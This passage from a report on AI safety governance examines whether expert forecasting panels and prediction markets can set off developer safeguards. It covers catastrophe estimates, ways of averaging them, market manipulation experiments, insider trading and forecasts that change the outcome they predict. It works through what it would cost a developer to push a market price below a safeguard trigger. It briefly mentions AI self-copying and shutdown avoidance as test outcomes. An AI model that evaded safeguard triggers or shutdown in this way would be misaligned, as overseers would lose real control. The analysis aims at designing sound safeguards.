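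Forecasters also update their views. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. A developer that applied a correction based on 2022 forecasts to these newer ones could adjust for the same error twice.

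Choosing better forecasters is another possible correction. The institute plans to identify the panellists who do best on questions with early answers and examine their longer-range forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, however, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no relation to estimates of long-run catastrophe, so it did not show whose long-run views to trust. Selecting forecasters this way might still help with questions a year or two ahead, the range that matters for building safeguards.

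The monthly panel could eventually supply enough outcomes to estimate a separate correction for each kind of question, including questions on which AI progress fell short of the forecast. For capability thresholds, the record so far consists of three yes-or-no questions and two dates forecast by one person, all about OpenAI. Until that record is longer, a developer would do better to allow a long lead time or set a low limit than to multiply a panel's forecast by a correction factor derived from questions about mathematics tests.

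## Estimates of AI catastrophe and how to combine them

Safeguard triggers are meant to prevent disasters, so developers might want to base one directly on the probability of a disaster. Four panels have estimated such probabilities since 2022. Their estimates for the years up to 2030 range from 0.0001% to more than 20%, partly because the organisers asked about different kinds of disaster. The method used to combine many people's answers into one figure can also determine whether a trigger fires.

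### The tournament and its sequel

The organisers of the 2022 tournament, whose participants badly underestimated AI's progress on tests, also asked about AI catastrophe. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar, in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the medians of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

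| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The gap between experts and superforecasters is widest for the near future, which matters most to a developer. The experts' estimate for a catastrophe by 2030 is 35 times the superforecasters', compared with about six times for a catastrophe by 2100.

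Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only a little of the gap between superforecasters and experts. A follow-up survey had participants assume that by 2070 there would be AI that could replace human labour cheaply or transform the world as much. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from nine times.

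The two groups agreed much more about priorities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 extra researchers, among the main threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share.

In April and May 2023, the institute tried to find out why the estimates differed so much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement. Eleven participants, nine of them superforecasters, were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other eleven were domain experts who were concerned about this risk. Over eight weeks, they read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

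The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so the remaining disagreement was not due to misunderstanding.

Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to close, on average, about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the two camps. A trigger that waited for the camps to agree might therefore never fire, even after a striking test result.

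Even the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40% from the concerned group. The two groups disagreed about how fast AI would change the world. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed to the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

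The 20% and 0.12% estimates don't come from a representative panel. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed with each other, and found the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism community.

### A smaller disaster

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its monthly panel about smaller and larger disasters from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The smaller one was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

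Here the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts. Their low extinction estimates therefore seem to reflect doubt that AI could kill on that scale, rather than general confidence in AI.

If such an event happens, both groups saw a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' 25% by their 62% gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems, and some expected transport accidents. A developer that used the 62% as a trigger for chatbot safeguards would therefore be responding partly to risks from drones and vehicles.

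The median expert put the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. By 2100, the probabilities were 2% and 10%. Because these forecasts are conditional, the higher probabilities under rapid progress may partly reflect other changes that participants imagined in a fast-moving world.

### What the MIT panel meant by 10%

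Much higher figures come from a Delphi study led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things such as democracy. Experts did this once assuming that governments and companies add no new protections against AI risks, and once assuming that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

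| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 (mean) | No new protections | Practical protections |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

Without new protections, 18 of the 24 risks reached 10%. Even with them, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

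These figures are hard to reconcile with the monthly panel's. The MIT panel gave "dangerous capabilities" alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The monthly panel's answers imply about a 16% chance by 2031 of any AI-driven event, with the same financial threshold and a threshold of only 50 deaths. Some of the difference arises because the MIT study also counted damage to privacy and democratic institutions, and losses that build up gradually. The rest may come from the study's method.

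Saeri and colleagues report means, whereas the monthly panel's figures are medians. Saeri and colleagues also found that experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were. With such disagreement, a few very high answers can raise the mean well above what most people said. The data are public, so anyone can recalculate the results with medians.

The answer format may have pushed the figures up too. An expert who had no idea and spread the points evenly would give catastrophe a 20% chance, about what the panel gave it for the two highest risks. The panel gave exposure to toxic content at least a 5% chance of catastrophe with protections in place, although one expert wrote that a catastrophe from toxic content alone was unlikely within five years.

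The ratings also depend on who gave them. Experts rated only risks in their own field, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about the risks they study. Some of the experts had nominated themselves. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 completed the survey.

A developer also cannot add the risks together, because they can overlap. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen, for example, could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. If the risks in the study overlapped completely, the combined chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest estimate for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn against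 inferring a high one.

They call 10% a descriptive reference level and note that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it. But they write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would probably make protections mandatory. The two frameworks they cite come from US agencies that build and run dams. Engineers can study past dam failures, but there is no comparable record for most of the 24 AI risks.

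### Means, medians and high percentiles

Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards once a panel's estimate of existential catastrophe passes 5%, and the panel consists of one typical member from each side of the adversarial collaboration. Two common ways of averaging their answers give opposite results:

arithmetic mean = (20% + 0.12%) / 2 ≈ 10%

geometric mean = √(20% × 0.12%) ≈ 1.5%

The developer has to act under the first rule but not under the second. Many forecasters average the odds rather than the probabilities, which gives 1.7% here.

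The result also depends on whom the developer invites. The next table assumes that every member of a camp gives that camp's median.

| Share of the panel that is concerned | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.4% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.5% | anywhere between 0.12% and 20% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 5.6% | 20% |

The arithmetic mean exceeds the 5% limit in every row. The geometric mean exceeds it only when three-quarters of the panel is concerned. The median jumps from one camp's answer to the other's when the majority changes, so inviting one more panelist could determine whether it exceeds the limit.

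The arithmetic mean makes sense if one camp is right and nobody knows which. If the true figure is equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, the overall chance is about 10%. The mean also suits a trigger based on expected deaths, which rise in proportion to the probability. But one person can move the mean a long way. If 19 panellists say 0.1% and one says 50%, the mean is 2.6%.

The geometric mean suits a panel whose members are all estimating the same thing and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when estimates span several orders of magnitude, and puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. In the discussion of the essay, Bates accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for simple means. A very low answer can drag the geometric mean down, however. If 19 panellists say 1%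 and one says 0.000001%, the result is 0.5%, and a single answer of zero makes the whole result zero.

Neither of those lone answers would change the median, so the median is a good choice when some panellists may have misread the question or want to influence the outcome. The organisers of the 2022 tournament used it for their main results. It works badly when a panel is split into two camps, as the table shows.

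If a trigger uses a panel's 75th percentile, about a quarter of the panel can set it off. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' 75th percentile for extinction by 2100 was 12%, four times their median, and the superforecasters' was 1%. Using a high percentile is defensible when the response takes little effort and missing a danger would do great harm, as with extra testing. It is much harder to defend when the response is to stop a product, because the most worried quarter of the panel could do that alone. A developer could test a model when the 75th percentile passes the limit and delay a release only when the median does.

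CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues for reporting more than one number. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance. Suppose a die has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. CSET proposes calling the first figure Belief and the second Plausibility. A developer could investigate when the upper figure is high and impose burdensome measures only when the lower figure is high too. The developer would still need to choose limits, but would avoid averaging conflicting estimates of 0.12% and 20% into a misleading 10%.

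### How little a quiet decade would reveal

It takes a long time to learn from experience which forecasters of rare events are right, so it matters more how their estimates are averaged. The biology survey's two main estimates of the yearly risk of an epidemic were 0.3% and 1.5%. Ten years would pass without an epidemic 97% of the time at the lower risk and 86% of the time at the higher, so a decade without one would favour the lower estimate by only 1.13 to one. An epidemic in those ten years would favour the higher estimate by almost five to one, but the trigger is meant to prevent it.

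Deciding between the two sides of the adversarial collaboration is even harder. Spread evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is about 0.0016% a year, and the other side's 20% is about 0.3% a year. Ten years without a catastrophe would favour the sceptics by about 1.03 to one. If the danger grows as AI becomes more capable, early years without a catastrophe would be even weaker evidence.

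### The case that such numbers are too unreliable

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that problems like these are a reason for governments to ignore the estimates. When they republished the essay in October 2026, they wrote that current estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. They object to estimates of existential risk from AI but not to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its monthly panel.

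Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that a state that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of open AI models, owes them a justification that reasonable people could not simply reject. They argue that a probability does not provide one unless the forecaster can explain where it came from. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so this part of their argument applies to a regulator that imposes a forecast-based trigger but not to a developer that adopts one voluntarily.

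They then consider the ways a forecaster could justify a number, one of which is past experience. An insurer can predict car accidents from records of similar drivers, but nothing in history closely resembles extinction caused by AI. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that nuclear escalation has hardly any precedent either, and that forecasting it is still useful. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus when she wrote this, also points to the platform's forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which were 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. Those forecasts are impressive, but forecasters had many past invasions to draw on, and the answer came within weeks.

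Another way to estimate a risk is to use a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, where the outcome depends on technical progress and how governments respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that without records or a theory, only personal judgement is left, and the judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the top quarter of AI experts gave at least a 12% chance of extinction by 2100, while the bottom quarter of superforecasters gave close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent machines.

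Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record of ordinary forecasts, a common reason for trusting a forecaster's judgement, cannot show whether the forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is equally good except for never giving a probability below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show that the first is better.

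That figure overstates the difficulty. In their example, the two people forecast different sets of events, and only 1% of those events have a probability below 1%. If both forecast the same events, about 80,000 would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough, because about five of the events would happen and the exaggerating forecaster would have expected ten. Collecting a thousand such questions would take years but is possible. But a forecaster could do well on them and still be wrong about extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that extinction from AI is unlike anything else matters more to their argument than the arithmetic.

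They also suspect that the numbers are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and they think a high estimate has become a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety. Combining forecasts does not remove a bias that most forecasters share. They acknowledge reasons to expect underestimates too, but set these aside because they think the people who want restrictions should have to prove their case. Panels have underestimated AI progress several times, which makes their position harder to accept. That doesn't mean panels also underestimate the risk of catastrophe, since a forecaster can be wrong about test scores and right about how hard it is to kill everyone.

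Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and policies should also work if the risk is high. Hickman argues that words such as "negligible" contain an estimate that the writer has not stated and nobody can check. A company that adds no safeguards because a risk seems too speculative has also judged how large that risk is.

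### Harms that forecasters can be scored on

Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's test scores and economic effects, because these outcomes occur often enough for forecasters to build a record. Harms can be forecast in a similar way. In a Financial Times column, Harford (2026) describes a new project, involving Tetlock, in which AI systems forecast disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of humanity. Harford doubts that exchanging estimates of doom is useful, but he notes that people can observe the smaller losses and might learn something from them about the larger ones.

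Small disasters are a better guide to large ones if the large ones are bigger versions of them. This is true of asteroids, and perhaps of computer worms, since the same kind of exploit can cause $1 billion or $10 billion in damage. It is less plausible for extinction caused by AI, because an AI system would have to overcome obstacles that a fraudster or a careless engineer never meets.

The monthly panel's forecasts of cybercrime losses can be checked against the FBI's annual figures. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If losses kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $84 billion by then, so even the higher forecast implies that growth will slow.

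A trigger based on such a figure could go off when reported fraud rises for reasons unrelated to any one developer's model. The losses that forecasters are scored on every year are also much smaller than those a developer's safety policy is meant to prevent. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, starts at hundreds of billions of dollars.

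## How accurate and how manipulable prediction markets are

A prediction market combines people's estimates into a price, so no organiser has to choose between a mean and a median. Traders who are more confident, or richer, buy more contracts and move the price further. Traders can react to news within minutes, whereas a panel's organisers have to ask everyone again. Markets would therefore suit safeguard triggers if they covered the right questions and nobody could cheaply push a price past the trigger threshold.

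### AI questions on markets and platforms

People bet real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi is a US exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. Polymarket runs on a blockchain, so anyone can see its trades, though not the traders' names. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) puts trading on Polymarket at about $7 billion in 2024. Users of both sites can bet on AI company news, such as when a developer will release its next model.

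Manifold has its own currency, mana. Users could not turn mana back into dollars, but during Rasooly and Rozzi's main study they could convert it into donations to charity. The site had around 10,000 active users in December 2023. Users write most of the questions and decide the answers. Metaculus has no trading and scores people's forecasts instead.

Questions about safety thresholds can attract very few people. Only one person had answered Metaculus's question about OpenAI's cyber levels. The 817 Manifold markets that Rasooly and Rozzi studied, many of them about AI, averaged 27 traders each, even after they excluded markets with fewer than ten. Astral Codex Ten complains that markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions and that people exploit loopholes in the wording.

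The wording of a forecasting question matters a great deal for AI harms. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) drew 327 forecasts from 67 people on a platform run by RAND, a US research institute. A yes required an attack to disrupt critical infrastructure in one of 19 countries before 1 July 2026. A two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could be enough disruption. But a government, security company or similar body had to link the attack to a state, and credible reports had to describe it as using AI. An attack on Spain or Poland would not have counted, nor would one whose use of AI went unnoticed.

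The final forecast was 4%, and the question resolved as no. That gives a Brier score of 0.0016, but as with the epidemic forecasts, a good score on one unlikely event is very little evidence of accuracy. The question's threshold was also far lower than OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

RAND has since closed the platform, leaving a read-only archive. Other projects have ended suddenly too. In September 2024 Manifold announced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, and it discontinued them the following February. In 2003 the US government cancelled its planned Policy Analysis Market, partly because critics feared that terrorists would place misleading trades to distract from their real targets. A company that writes a market into its safety policy therefore needs to name a substitute in case the market disappears.

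### Long waits and small probabilities

Rasooly and Rozzi review research in which prediction market prices have often predicted events at least as well as expert polls. On Manifold, events priced at about 40% have happened about 40% of the time. Manifold's Brier scores are slightly worse than those of Metaculus, which has no trading, so trading may not add much accuracy by itself.

This record covers elections, sport and many other subjects, but it is weak evidence about rare events or events many years away. Researchers seldom study long-range forecasts because they would have to wait years for the answers. Traders have to wait too, and their money earns nothing in the meantime unless the exchange pays interest.

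Suppose an event has a true probability *q*, and traders could earn a yearly return *i* by putting their money elsewhere for *T* years. A trader who wants at least that return will buy a "yes" contract only if it costs less than

*q* / (1 + *i*)^*T*

and will bet against the event only if "yes" costs more than

1 − (1 − *q*) / (1 + *i*)^*T*

Between these two prices, even a trader who knows the true probability has no reason to trade. With a 4% return elsewhere, the ranges are:

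| True probability | Prices nobody would correct, one year ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% to 4.8% | 0.8% to 18.6% |
| 10% | 9.6% to 13.5% | 8.2% to 26.0% |
| 50% | 48.1% to 51.9% | 41.1% to 58.9% |

A long wait before a market resolves usually pushes up the price of an unlikely event, because someone betting against it has to lock up nearly a dollar to gain a few cents. A price of 4% for a disaster next year could therefore mean a 4% chance or a 1% chance. A developer that had promised to act at 2% could not tell whether the probability had reached that level.

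Fees widen the range of wrong prices that traders can't profit from correcting. Manifold charged 5% on withdrawals from its dollar-linked markets. A newcomer who paid 97 cents for a "no" contract and won a dollar could withdraw only 95 cents, a loss of 2 cents. Newcomers therefore had no financial reason to join the site to correct a "yes" price below 5%.

An exchange can solve much of this by paying interest on the money in open contracts, but it can't ensure that winners are paid after a catastrophe. If AI kills most of humanity, few winners will collect, so a contract on extinction is worth almost nothing to a buyer however likely extinction is, and its price would be too low.

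The distortion is much smaller over short periods. Three months ahead, the range is roughly 1% to 2% for a 1% event and 49.5% to 50.5% for a 50% event. Markets are therefore best suited to short-term questions, such as whether a model will pass a particular hacking test this quarter. They are poorly suited to estimating the yearly risk of an epidemic, which the biology panels put at 0.3%.

### Experiments on manipulation

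Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in laboratory markets in 2006. Participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. The experimenters told half the traders one amount it would not pay and the other half another, so the group as a whole had enough information to work out what it would pay. In some sessions, some traders also earned more if the price was higher. These traders bid high, but the prices were no less accurate, because the other traders allowed for the bias when deciding which offers to accept.

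Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, give a theoretical reason why manipulation can make prices more accurate on average. A manipulator trades at bad prices, and better-informed people can profit from that. In their model, the other traders don't know exactly what price the manipulator wants. They can allow for the average bias, so it doesn't affect the price, but the remaining uncertainty makes good information more valuable. This gives more traders a reason to become informed.

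The argument depends on traders being able to find out more. In the laboratory experiments, each trader started with part of the answer. But if the question is whether an unreleased model has reached the Critical level, the best evidence is inside the company, and outsiders may have no legal way to get it, no matter how much they could profit.

Rasooly and Rozzi tested manipulation on the prediction market site Manifold. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. They bought enough "yes" shares to raise the price by five percentage points in one group, bought enough "no" shares to lower it by five points in another, and left the third alone. They included only markets where a five-point move cost no more than 200 mana, then worth $2.

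Other traders only partly corrected the prices. The gap between the raised and lowered markets started at ten points and was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. A single trade worth two dollars or less was still affecting the average price two months later.

The researchers repeated the experiment on 110 of Manifold's dollar-linked markets, moving prices up or down by four points. The trades cost $15.72 on average and $175 at most. Other traders again reversed part of the change, but throughout the week or so of data, the raised markets had a higher average price than the lowered ones. Using real money did not prevent manipulation, at least in markets this small.

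An earlier experiment suggested instead that manipulation fades quickly. The economist Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks in the 1990s, and their effect on the odds seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes. But he cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, and bettors see similar races every day, so they probably agree more closely about what the odds should be than prediction market traders do.

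Rasooly and Rozzi explain the persistence with a model in which traders learn from the price. A trader who starts with belief π and sees a price *p* moves to

π′ = λ*p* + (1 − λ)π

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the price. Suppose a trader believes an event has a 30% chance, gives the price half the weight, and sees that somebody has pushed it to 36%. The new belief is 33%, so the trader will push the price back only part of the way. If λ is 1, nobody pushes back at all. Even with λ at zero, the price recovered only about 40% of the way in a simulation with 11 traders whose beliefs were spread evenly, because each of them would risk only so much money.

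Outsiders have little evidence of their own about a company's unreleased model, so they would probably rely heavily on the market price. That makes questions about safety thresholds easier to manipulate than questions about elections, for which traders have polls.

Prices recovered more in markets with more traders. After a week, they had gone 33% of the way back in markets with at least the median number of traders, compared with 17% in the others. They had also gone 47% of the way back where Metaculus had the same question, compared with 23% elsewhere. Only 9% of the markets were also on Metaculus, and that second difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. Still, it suggests that publishing an independent panel's forecast beside the price would be a cheap precaution for a developer or regulator that uses a market.

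The experiment is limited evidence about larger markets. The pushes were small enough to look like ordinary trading, and Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that very large ones would be less convincing. They also excluded questions resolving after 2025 because very long-run questions are less typical of other platforms, though they note that such questions may be relatively easy to manipulate.

Suspicion of manipulation can also do harm, even when no manipulation occurs. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, had participants act as managers who could base decisions on a market's price. When the managers merely suspected manipulation, they made too little use of the information in the price and chose worse policies. A regulator who distrusted a market might likewise ignore a correct warning.

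### What it costs to move a price

A sponsor can keep a market active by paying for an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade. A common type uses a logarithmic scoring rule. Its subsidy parameter *b*, in dollars, sets how much money it takes to move the price. If the true probability is *p* and somebody pushes the price from *p* to *s*, that person's expected loss is

*b* × [*p* ln(*p*/*s*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *s*))]

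If a contract pays out when a model reaches Critical this year, the true probability might be 60%. A developer might want the price at 40%, below a trigger set at 50%. The expression in brackets is then 0.081, so with *b* at $10,000 the developer's expected loss is about $811.

The developer buys about 8,109 "no" contracts at an average of 50 cents, for $4,055. Each has a 40% chance of paying a dollar, so together they are worth an expected $3,244, which is $811 less than they cost. If the model does not reach Critical, the developer makes a profit of $4,055.

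A manipulator may need to move the price much less if it is already near the limit. If the true probability is 52%, pushing the price down to 48% costs an expected $32. Pushing it up to 52% when the true probability is 48% costs the same, so a company could set off the trigger to delay a rival's product.

A delayed release costs far more than the push. CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models* gives Anthropic's annualised revenue as $81 billion at the end of October 2026, or about $3.1 billion every two weeks. Most of that would continue during a delay, because customers would keep using the older models. But if a two-week delay cost only 1% of that revenue, the loss would be $31 million, about 38,000 times the cost of the push.

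Closing that gap with a bigger subsidy would be too expensive. Making the push cost an expected $31 million would require a *b* of about $383 million. The sponsor of a market that opened at 50% could then lose up to *b* × ln 2, or about $265 million.

Other traders can make manipulation more expensive without a subsidy. Suppose the developer tries to hold the price at 40 cents and well-informed traders spend $10 million on "yes" contracts at that price. They get 25 million contracts, each worth 60 cents on average, so the developer expects to lose $5 million if it is the seller in every trade. The traders would have to spend $62 million to make the manipulation as expensive for the developer as the two-week delay. Few people would risk that much on one company's test results, especially if they feared that the seller had seen the results.

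Besides trading losses, a developer that manipulated a market on a regulated exchange could face legal action, and proof of the manipulation would badly damage its reputation. Traders can also report suspicious patterns, which are easier to see on a public ledger. These deterrents are probably stronger than the $811, but they depend on somebody tracing the trades to the company.

Averaging the price over several weeks would stop a manipulator from succeeding with a brief push just before a decision. It would help less against pushes like Rasooly and Rozzi's, whose effect mostly lasted a month. Reducing what a manipulator can gain is more promising. If a high price only obliges a developer to run an extra test, the developer gains little by lowering it and a rival gains little by raising it. The price would also be easier to interpret, because traders would not have to guess whether a delay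 triggered by a high price would prevent the event they were betting on.

### Trading by insiders

Early in 2026 OpenAI told its employees that it had fired one of them for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets, including Polymarket. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of Wired's original report.

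Unusual Whales, a financial data company, told Wired that it had found 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket accounts, all on OpenAI news since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 accounts that had never traded before bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. Unusual Whales judged the trades by features such as account age and bet size, which doesn't prove that employees made them, since friends, suppliers or lucky strangers can produce the same pattern. In December 2025, The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* described four accounts that made over $13,000 in total by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December, which it did on 11 December with GPT-5.2.

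In the largest case, on 27 May 2026, US prosecutors and the CFTC charged a software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with trading on confidential Google data about the year's most popular searches. According to Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets*, the authorities allege that he risked about $2.7 million and made about $1.2 million.

None of these cases involved a bet on a safety threshold, but insiders could easily trade on those too. Their trades would make the price more informative. On 6 August, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, only people inside the company and its advisers could have known about the test results. If some of them had bought contracts on a Critical model, the price would have risen before the announcement the next day. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly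 Hits OpenAI*, Polymarket and Kalshi once courted insiders on the grounds that their bets were a useful "signal".

The same profits reward leaks and give staff a financial stake in the decision. Suppose an employee who tests models buys 20,000 contracts at 30 cents each, for $6,000. If OpenAI declares the model Critical, the employee gains $14,000. The same employee may also write the test report or advise on the rating. A colleague who bet against the declaration would gain from a lenient rating, or from a declaration made just after the contract expired.

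Insider trading also makes manipulation more convincing. If traders know that employees sometimes bet, they may take a sudden fall in the price for inside news and sell too. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, this would mean a higher λ, and a false price would last longer.

Companies and exchanges have begun to address insider trading on prediction markets. OpenAI prohibits employees from using confidential information for personal gain, including on these markets. But few companies' rules clearly cover them, according to Proskauer's *Do Your Insider Trading Policies Cover the Prediction Markets?*, and a plan that governs trading in a company's own shares does not. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* gives the example of an Anthropic employee who trades Kalshi contracts about a model's release date. According to WireByte's *Kalshi Mandates Job Disclosures to Combat Insider Trading* (2026),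 Kalshi announced in June 2026 that users would have to disclose their employer before making certain high-risk bets.

The CFTC treats insider trading on these markets as fraud and has brought four cases, including the one against Spagnuolo. National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* explains that the agency relies on the misappropriation theory, which makes it illegal to trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. An employee who bets on an employer's secret test results would fit that description well.

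The courts have not settled the limits of the CFTC's authority. In the Google case, the defence argues that the trading took place outside the United States. The agency's authority also depends on whether the event could have financial, economic or commercial consequences, which is hard to show for a list of popular searches. Such consequences should be easier to show for a safety threshold, since crossing one can delay a product worth billions.

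A company that trades on its own secrets may be harder to charge with insider trading. The CFTC brought a case against George Santos, a former congressman who allegedly bet on whether he would attend the president's State of the Union address. The agency did not accuse him of insider trading, because the information was his own. It charged him with manipulation for allegedly making misleading statements about his plans, and the case has since settled. Similarly, a developer that quietly bet on its own threshold decision might owe no duty to anyone else, because the information is its own, but it could still face a manipulation charge if it misled the market.

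Restrictions on who may trade would cover this gap. Former CFTC commissioner Dan Berkovitz argued for them at an event covered by The Block's *Kalshi's Quintenz says insider trading is 'just easier to see'* (2026). He said exchanges need rules for employees of the organisations involved in a contract and for people who can influence its outcome. He thought the CFTC still had work to do on defining who these people are. The Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026) notes that some exchanges already have prohibitions that may go further than federal law.

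For a market on a safety threshold, such a rule should exclude the developer, its staff and outside testers with access to the model, and probably its rivals too. The remaining traders could not influence the rating and would have no stake in it beyond their bets. They would not see the test results either, so in early August they would have had to estimate Astra's abilities from older models and public benchmarks, as a panel would.

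## What theory says when a forecast triggers the action it predicts

A forecast becomes hard to interpret once somebody acts on it, even if nobody manipulates it. Suppose the yearly risk of some serious harm is 10% without safeguards and 1% with them, and a developer must add the safeguards whenever a panel's forecast of that risk exceeds 5%. Any forecast above 5% then lowers the risk to 1%, while any forecast of 5% or less leaves it at 10%. However much the panel knows, it can't give a forecast that matches the resulting risk.

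Under other rules, two different forecasts can both be correct. Suppose the question is whether a developer will declare a model Critical this quarter, and a forecast above 40% obliges the developer to run extra tests. The chance of a declaration is 20% without those tests and 60% with them, because they may reveal abilities that the developer would otherwise miss. Forecasts of 20% and 60% are then both correct, so two equally well-informed panels could give different answers.

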